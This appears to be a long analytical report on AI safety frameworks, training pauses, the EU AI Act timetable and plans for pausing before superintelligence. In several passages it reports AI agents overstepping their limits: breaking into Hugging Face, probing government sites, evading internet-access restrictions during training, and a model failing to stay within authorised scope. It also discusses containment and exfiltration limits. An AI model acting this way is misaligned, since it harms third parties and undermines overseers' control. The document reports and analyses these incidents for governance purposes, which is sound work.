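The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans come with two new kinds of document. One, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. For example, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its important AI development work and use AI to search them for threats. It also wants its own staff to become better at breaking its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The company calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments and promises to grade its own progress.

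Anthropic must publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months, describing what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, its recent pace, it will roughly triple in six months. Anthropic must therefore publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

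Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, but both concern only "highly capable" models, which have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

1. *Anthropic is ahead.* It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then delays until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
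2. *All competitors are careful.* It has strong evidence that every company with such a model can make that argument. It then delays until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

Neither situation is likely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all announced new leading models in September 2026, so a clear lead would be hard to show. The second commitment lapses if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic can still pause in other cases and promises to "strongly consider" doing so.

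The threshold is demanding. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If the software and computing behind Anthropic's models normally improved ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year (9 × 9). METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but automation may explain only part of that, so the estimate does not show that the company has crossed the threshold.

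Outside opinion on the new policy was divided. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI judged that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company wouldn't keep, but thought the net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how others reacted. GovAI also counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

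If Anthropic would have broken the old pledge under pressure, outsiders were better off knowing that. But some of them may have joined or supported the company because of the pledge, and they can't easily undo that. The pledge was also never tested, because Anthropic withdrew it before the company had to choose between stopping and falling behind.

Early progress on the Roadmap is only weak evidence for or against the plan working. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of its goals. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and written an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These steps are preparatory and don't show that Anthropic's models became safer.

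### When a company can't rule it out

Many of the thresholds took effect because a company could not show that its model was below them. For example, suppose a threshold is that novices using the model complete a dangerous laboratory task at least half the time. If seven of 20 people in a trial succeed, the success rate is 35 percent. With so few people, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 18 to 57 percent, so the company can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. If 70 of 200 people succeed, the rate is still 35 percent, but the range narrows to about 29 to 42 percent and the company can rule it out.

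When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, a cautious company assumes that it has. This puts the burden of poor evidence on the developer, which can either run a better test or pay for the safeguards. The recorded date of a crossing is therefore often the date when the company's tests could no longer rule one out. The model may reach the threshold months later, or its successor may be the first to reach it.

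Anthropic handled at least one uncertain case differently. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, one of the precautions that crossing the threshold would have required.

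In June 2026, Anthropic said in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. It had revised that threshold two weeks earlier to follow the threat more closely.

Companies may revise a threshold as a model approaches it because that is when they examine the wording most closely and notice its flaws. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a company changing the threshold to avoid crossing it. Anthropic could make the distinction easier by publishing, with each revision, how its latest model would have scored under the old wording.

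### OpenAI from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's main ratings under its *Preparedness Framework* show the same pattern of precaution first and evidence later.

| Date | Model | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definite evidence |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out |
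| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | More evidence and further tests |

These dates put seven months between the High and Critical ratings for cyber models, but OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only as a precaution. If the first truly High model came out in May, the interval was four months. The ratings serve their purpose of showing when OpenAI's safeguards had to change, but they are a poor measure of how fast capability grew.

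OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets without human direction. Two days after giving Astra that rating, OpenAI began releasing it. The release started with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI planned to add paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

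Astra received the strictest rating in the framework but still reached the public, because the framework allows release once safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI had spent much of August preparing them. The framework did lead OpenAI to withhold one dangerous ability and release the rest, whereas with GPT-2 it had held back whole models by size. This approach is more precise, but it depends on the model's refusals working, because anyone who gets around them can use the withheld ability. Stages that last only days also give OpenAI little chance to learn from the first users before the next group arrives.

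OpenAI staged a separate release on 5 November more slowly. It gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a few vetted customers, and planned to extend access to all approved members of its security programme over the following weeks. On the same day, it opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to the whole programme. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and to build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown.

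Here the delay gives maintainers time to repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. OpenAI had already sent 304 critical findings, with proposed fixes, to the people who maintain Linux. The benefit lasts only until a competitor or a criminal group has an equally good model, and the fixes protect users only once they install them.

### Two models held back

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mostly ones that defend widely used software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic staged the release by user group, but no threshold in its policy called for this. Even version 3.4 of the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, only for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

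This example supports judgement over fixed rules, since Anthropic acted on a danger that wasn't on its list. But the same freedom would have allowed Anthropic to release the model widely without breaking a commitment.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is the best evidence so far that a company's internal review can stop a planned release. The decision delayed a flagship model when intense competition gave OpenAI strong commercial reasons to release it.

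The reason for holding GPT-6.1 Astra back was also unusual. The model failed because of how it behaved, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to guard against a model's own misbehaviour as well as misuse by people, but it sets no figure for how often a model may exceed its instructions. The decision that this model did so too often was therefore a matter of judgement. OpenAI could make the next decision easier to check by publishing the test and the failure rate it will accept.

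### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its latest models twice between July and October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first pause to July, after the attack on Hugging Face became public. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

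*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent. The overhead will probably matter more in the long run than the two-week pause, because permanent monitoring uses computing power in every later project.

Anthropic took similar steps after its models breached real organisations during outside cybersecurity evaluations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had stopped such evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

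OpenAI's second pause began in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. It resumed training on 1 October after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause lasted 11 days.

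The eleven-day pause lasted about a tenth of the time METR's horizon now takes to double. Even if it delayed everything by eleven days, the horizon on any given date would be only about 7 percent shorter than without the pause. A pause this short gives engineers time to repair a known fault, but it hardly slows AI development. OpenAI also decided for itself that its condition was met, and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

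Much of what the companies did in 2025 and 2026 followed from their frameworks, but they improvised some of the most important steps.

| Step | Had the company's framework foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI applies High safeguards in biology and cybersecurity | Yes |
| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview | No, it had no cyber threshold |
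| OpenAI holds its largest training run in August | Partly: a Critical model needs safeguards during development |
| OpenAI withholds Astra's full cyber abilities from the public | Partly: it had to reduce the risk but could choose how |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly: it had to guard against misbehaviour but had set no limit |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause training after incidents | No, the incidents prompted the pauses |

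The frameworks worked best against the threat companies had thought about most, members of the public asking a released model for dangerous help, and were weakest against AI agents that cause harm by themselves during testing or training. The Seoul commitments mention risks "before and during training", so companies had recognised in 2024 that risks could arise before release, but they had not agreed on what event would make them stop.

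An incident is also a worse trigger than a test result because someone has already been harmed. But it is harder to dispute. OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into another company's systems without having to estimate a probability.

### Who runs the gates

Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, wrote that OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving in July 2026 and that the company planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of that month. OpenAI denied this, but the newspaper did not withdraw its story. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the report and then added the denial, in which a spokesperson said that the company had "not disbanded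 the Preparedness team" and that its leaders for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

In both accounts, separate people now handle separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. This matters for risks that cross categories. For example, an agent that uses hacking skills to escape a test is a problem for both the cybersecurity lead and whoever studies self-improvement. There is no sign that the change made OpenAI more lenient in its ratings, since it gave Astra its first Critical rating about a month later. Safety staff may still find it harder to stop a project when they report to an executive who also oversees research and wants to finish it.

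OpenAI has since let outsiders see more of the process. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safety reviews before research, internal deployment and public release. The first two reviews come at the points where the summer's incidents occurred. OpenAI still makes the final decision at each review.

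## Have governments kept to their phased AI timetables?

A government that has written a date into law must pass another law to move it, so its timetable is easier to check than that of a company like OpenAI, which can change its review process whenever its executives choose. European Union lawmakers moved such a date in July 2026, when they postponed the largest group of duties in the AI Act six days before companies were due to start meeting them.

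### Europe's calendar

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties scheduled to begin in stages over the next three years. The European Commission's *Recital 179* page gives the reasons for this order. Bans on the most harmful uses, such as systems that manipulate people, came first because lawmakers thought the risk unacceptable. Rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude, came next because the technology was moving fast. Governments had to appoint regulators by the same date, a year before most other duties were due to begin, so that they would be working when companies needed them.

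Duties for *high-risk* systems came last. Some of these systems help people make decisions in fields such as hiring, education and policing. Others are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. Part of this order was necessary, since certifiers had to be in place before they could certify a medical device. The rest reflects a judgement about which dangers were most urgent.

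The table compares the original dates with what had happened by early December 2026. Most of the original dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First bans; staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 | On time |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | On time |
| National regulators in place | 2 August 2025 | Late in many countries |
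| Power to enforce the general-purpose rules | 2 August 2026 | On time |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | On time, but older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk systems in listed fields | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent | None | Added in 2026, applied from 2 December |

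### Why the high-risk duties moved

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, lawmakers blamed technical standards that were not ready and countries that had been slow to set up their regulators.

Standards matter because the Act's own requirements are general. For example, the maker of a program that ranks job applicants must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard can specify how to measure accuracy, and regulators presume that a company following an approved standard complies with the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025.

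The Commission missed its own deadlines too. It was supposed to explain by February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, but it published only a draft, in May, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Its guidance on reporting serious incidents, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later.

The Omnibus also made two changes that had nothing to do with late standards. Employers no longer have to make sure that staff understand AI, only to support their learning, and simpler paperwork now extends to firms with up to about 750 employees. Both changes fit the Commission's wider campaign to make European business more competitive. But lawmakers kept the core requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that cutting costs wasn't their only aim.

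In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards and certification bodies were ready, and no later than December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The law that passed has a fixed timeline instead, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties might have started sooner under the Commission's proposal, but a fixed timeline lets companies plan because they know when the duties will begin. If the standards are late again, however, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027 that they faced in 2026.

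In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities warned that the delay could weaken the protection of fundamental rights while AI was changing quickly. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

For some products, the delay will also last much longer than the 16 months between the old date and the new one. Under a grace period in the Act, a company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell it unchanged in 2030. Companies that update their software often may soon lose this exemption, but the controller in a lift might not change for a decade.

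The delay was also unfair to companies that had prepared on time. They spent money on lawyers and testing that slower rivals saved, and they now have less reason to believe the next deadline will hold.

### What started on time

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. The Commission did not delay them, even though its code of practice, which shows developers how they can comply, was late. The code was due by 2 May and came out ten weeks later, on 10 July.

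Developers then had a year in which the Commission could not fine them. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on schedule (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026) and first used them on 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The office sent formal questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release to a group that included some developers of the world's most advanced models. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. A rule can therefore take effect on schedule long before regulators know whether companies are following it.

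In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins that summer. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the office would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

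The Commission's reading is a sensible way to cover harm before release, but courts may not accept it, because lawmakers based much of the Act on product safety law, which usually starts to apply when a company puts something on sale. If courts do accept it, developers will have a reason to secure their tests as carefully as their products. Otherwise, an agent could cause serious damage in Europe before its developer had any obligations to the AI Office under these rules.

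In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines could reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

The AI Office may also lack the staff for several such cases. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

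### A ban that was not on the calendar

While postponing the high-risk duties, lawmakers added a new ban. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X after its Grok tool produced sexualised images of real people, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By 2 December, about 11 months later, the EU had banned AI systems that make such images without the person's consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Companies will not have to follow the rules for high-risk systems until more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them in April 2021.

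The ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if people can predictably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the maker has not installed reasonable safeguards. A company that breaks the ban can be fined €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

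The ban took effect on schedule, but preparations were again incomplete. On the first day, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the regulators due in August 2025, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission was still collecting comments on its draft guidelines for the ban, with a deadline of 8 January 2027.

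Lawmakers waited until everything was ready before applying the high-risk duties, but they didn't wait with the ban because it was easier to start early. A website built to undress people in photographs is illegal under any reading of the guidelines, whereas the maker of a hiring tool needs to know exactly what to test.

### China's targets for growth and use

China's government has published AI timetables that reach further ahead, but most of their numbers are about how much AI the country will build and use. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out three steps in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).

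| Year | Aim | Target for the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's leading countries | More than 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs, with some technologies leading the world | More than 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan |

China probably met the first financial target, but estimates of the margin vary. The research company iResearch put the core industry at about 151 billion yuan in 2020, while the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, put the AI industry at about 303 billion. In January 2026, the industry ministry estimated that the core industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the second target and already above the target for 2030.

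Those figures do not show that China reached its 2030 goal five years early. The "core" industry has no fixed list of companies, so the total can grow because officials count more firms. Revenue is also a poor measure of research progress. The technical aims are harder to assess because "major breakthroughs" has no threshold, but the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American reasoning models with its R1 model in January 2025. No one can tell how much of the growth the plan caused, since Chinese companies had strong commercial reasons to invest in AI without it.

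In August 2025, the State Council added the *AI Plus* initiative, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. China is supposed to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035, but the State Council gave no percentage for that stage.

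It also did not define adoption. The 70 percent could be a share of people, companies or devices sold, and whether China meets the target could depend on which is used. If 700 of a city's 1,000 equal-sized companies buy an AI agent and a tenth of the staff in each use it, adoption is 70 percent of companies but only 7 percent of workers. One possible measure is the share of the population that uses generative AI, which the China Internet Network Information Center put at 36.5 percent in June 2025. That share would have to nearly double by 2027 to meet the target.

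A country can meet a target for AI use without making AI safer, so China's rules on risk need a separate assessment from these numbers. The 2017 plan called for an initial system of AI laws and safety assessment by 2025. Officials have since issued several binding rules, but mostly in response to new products. They published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version took effect that August. Rules for labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025, and rules for humanlike AI companions in July 2026. A general AI law was on the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. China thus met part of its aim for regulation, though not in the way a reader of the plan might have expected.

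### American phases and American reactions

The United States has no national law comparable to the AI Act, so the clearest American timetables are in the states. California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most advanced models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, state officials must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

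New York's RAISE Act starts a year later, on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Developers must register with the state from November 2026, WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026). They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a phased law, SB 315.

Californian lawmakers also postponed the date from which large AI companies must mark generated images, video and audio, moving it from January 2026 to 2 August. The EU's transparency rules were due to start the same day. Large online platforms have until January 2027 to meet related duties, and camera makers until 2028.

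The US government moved quickly in September 2026 without a phased timetable. In the middle of the month, President Trump was still rejecting rules for AI, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. By 29 September, he had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (September 2026). On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

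The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could still find problems that a company's staff had missed, but a company that disliked the findings could legally leave the accord.

The United States and China also agreed in September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. American officials called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The reporting channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other, because officials could ask whether it was an accident before they responded.

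On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, so that attack can't have prompted it, even though the inquiry looks like another reaction to the summer's attacks.

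### Why some dates held and others slipped

Late preparation is the best explanation for the European delays. The high-risk duties depended on standards bodies, certifiers and 27 national governments, and several of these had to finish their work before companies could comply. Even if each government independently had a 95 percent chance of appointing its regulator on time, the chance that all 27 would do so would be 25 percent (0.95²⁷). The rules for general-purpose models, which depended mainly on the Commission and a small number of developers, were not postponed. Planners could predict delays by counting how many separate organisations must finish their work before a phase can start.

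Late preparation does not fully explain the delays. It does not always stop a phase, since lawmakers started the deepfake ban before some regulators were in place. Lawmakers also had political reasons to give business more time. If Europe's standards are ready in 2027 and lawmakers postpone the high-risk duties again, competitiveness will have been a more important cause than late preparation.

Punctuated equilibrium, in which long calm periods are broken by sudden change, fits the deepfake ban and the White House accord well, since both followed public alarm and moved much faster than ordinary legislation. It fits the FTC inquiry poorly if Axios is right about the timing. The Omnibus was also a large change, but it came from months of complaints about costs and missing standards rather than a sudden shock. Shocks seem to explain the timing of new measures better than the delays to old ones.

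Earlier rules also shape what governments can do after a shock. European lawmakers already had a list of banned AI practices, backed by fines and regulators, so they could add sexual deepfakes to it. Trump had no comparable federal law to amend and did not want one, so he turned to a voluntary agreement. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, presented the final RAISE Act as building on California's framework, which makes it easier for a developer to follow both. These are modest examples of path dependence. Early rules influence later ones but do not necessarily lock governments in, since the Omnibus took only eight months to go from proposal to law.

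In *The Last Vote* (2025), Sahoo and Chhawacharia defend phased governance on different grounds. They argue that a government cannot impose a full system at once because the public cares little about large risks before a crisis, regulators lack technical skill, companies resist, and rules made without public involvement lack legitimacy. They propose starting with two years of voluntary cooperation and small trials, such as tests of political chatbots by city governments. The next two years would bring mandatory checks on high-risk uses. The rules would expand to medium-risk uses over another two years, followed by a permanent phase of testing and revision.

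The European experience supports their point about capacity. Regulators have to be set up before they can enforce rules, and the AI Office had a year to prepare before it could fine developers. Support can also grow as rules prove workable. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, after joining it. But their first reason is an argument against a timetable measured in months. If the public only starts to care after a crisis, support for strict rules may come in month 3 or month 60, and a government still running small trials will have no such rules ready to pass.

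Two years is also a long time to wait for mandatory checks. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100-fold in that time. Some duties need much less preparation than others. For example, a state can require companies to report serious incidents before it has staff who can test models, and those reports would help it decide which skills its regulators need first.

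## Can a staged plan carry the world to superintelligence?

Sahoo and Chhawacharia's first three phases would take a government six years. Other planners have looked further ahead, to the arrival of superintelligence and beyond. They all put safety first, but they disagree about how capable AI should become before people pause to make it safe and how long that pause could last.

### Three plans that start with safety

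In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord set out three phases for humanity. In the first, people reach *existential security*, a lasting state of low risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The second is the *long reflection*, when people work out what kind of future would be best. In the third, they try to achieve it.

Ord chose this order because a disaster in the first phase would prevent the other two, whereas delaying the third would lose comparatively little. He put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with AI as the largest source. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have only a 16 percent chance of lasting another thousand years ((5/6)¹⁰), which leaves little time to reflect.

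The long reflection has attracted the most criticism. The economist Robin Hanson, in the blog post *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), objected that it would take something like a world government to stop everyone from making irreversible changes, and that such a government might never give up power. William MacAskill, who supports the idea, writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people may first have to lock in some institutions to keep the future open. The phase also has no clear end, because people who disagree about ethics will probably disagree about whether the reflection is over.

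Ord's version is milder than the one Hanson attacks. Ord requires only that people be confident enough before each irreversible step, not that they finish reflecting before they act. That is easier to defend, but someone still has to decide which steps are irreversible and stop those who disagree.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues) in 2024. Its three phases are safety, stability and flourishing. In the first, governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years by banning AI that improves AI and AI that can break out of its computing environment, and by licensing the most powerful systems. In the second, they build international institutions, because a ban in one country achieves little if another country carries on. In the third, and only then, scientists develop the understanding they need to build powerful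 AI that stays under human control.

The first phase gets harder to enforce as it goes on. If the cost of training a given system halved every year, it would fall about a millionfold in 20 years (2²⁰), and regulators would have to watch smaller and smaller projects.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a shorter sequence in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, then the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and finally governments would cooperate globally. One willing company can start the first step, but the second requires cooperation from its competitors and the third from rival states. Starting with evaluators is also practical because companies are unlikely to slow down together unless someone can check that the others have slowed.

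Only the first step has made much progress. Anthropic committed to it on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators in November. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). The White House accord and the US-China talks, both from September, set no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. An agreement among competitors to slow down could break competition law, so the second step may need a government's permission before the third has begun.

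### The deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is much more detailed than any of these. It is a year-by-year story, with more than a dozen supplements, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. Without that deal, the AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
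| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability, and other companies catch up |
| Mid-2030s | They hold AI at the level of the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 percent of Americans have paid work |
| 2038 | Alignment has become a science, with standard methods for making a model honest |
| 2040 | People hand some powers to AI, and superintelligence follows |

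Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, summarised the deal in four principles in a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Countries buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. AI companies publish how they train their models and what happens on their research computers, though customers' conversations stay private. Other companies and countries get the chance to catch up, so that no small group controls the best AI. Governments keep progress reversible by ensuring they can destroy new data centres if the deal fails.

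Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how each government could check on the other without having to trust it. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would trace existing chips through customer records and the enormous amounts of electricity that large data centres use, then move them to licensed sites that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

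The economy would still grow quickly during the slowdown. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that US output in the scenario grows by a little over 80 percent a year from 2033 to 2039. Seven years of that growth would make the economy about 60 times as large. A citizens' dividend replaces lost wages. The reviewer thinks the growth figures are too high, and the economic part of the scenario could be badly wrong without affecting the case for controlling dangerous AI. Such an error would matter more to the politics, since the promise of shared wealth is one reason for people to support the deal.

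### Why the pause stops at expert level

Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose expert-level AI because they think people could still control it even if they couldn't trust it. As Alexander describes it, the AIs run in guarded data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. At 100 kilobits a second, for example, a 10-terabyte model would take about 25 years to copy.

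But AIs that do useful work have to send out their results. A million of them, each writing 400 bytes of text a second, would send 10 terabytes in about seven hours. For data centres that serve the public, security would therefore depend on checking the text's content, which is much harder than limiting how fast it is sent.

During the pause, billions of these AIs work on alignment, starting with how to get honest research from AIs that may not share human aims. If the research succeeds, governments give aligned AI the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. If the research fails, the pause can continue.

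Waiting 50 years instead of ten would allow more time for alignment, but Alexander argues that agreements between rivals decay. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. If the AI deal had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57 percent chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, but only an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 years.

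A long pause would also give cheats more time. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked whether a more brain-like design might shorten that time. The reply was that sudden advances requiring so little computing power have been rare. Even without a breakthrough, as chips and methods improve, a small laboratory may eventually be able to train systems that now require a huge data centre.

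During the pause, governments may not build superintelligence until researchers solve alignment, and the researchers have to finish before the deal collapses or a secret project catches up. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do it alone in a decade, but he finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with the help of a billion trustworthy AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people. The plan therefore depends on making the first AIs trustworthy enough to help solve the rest of the alignment problem.

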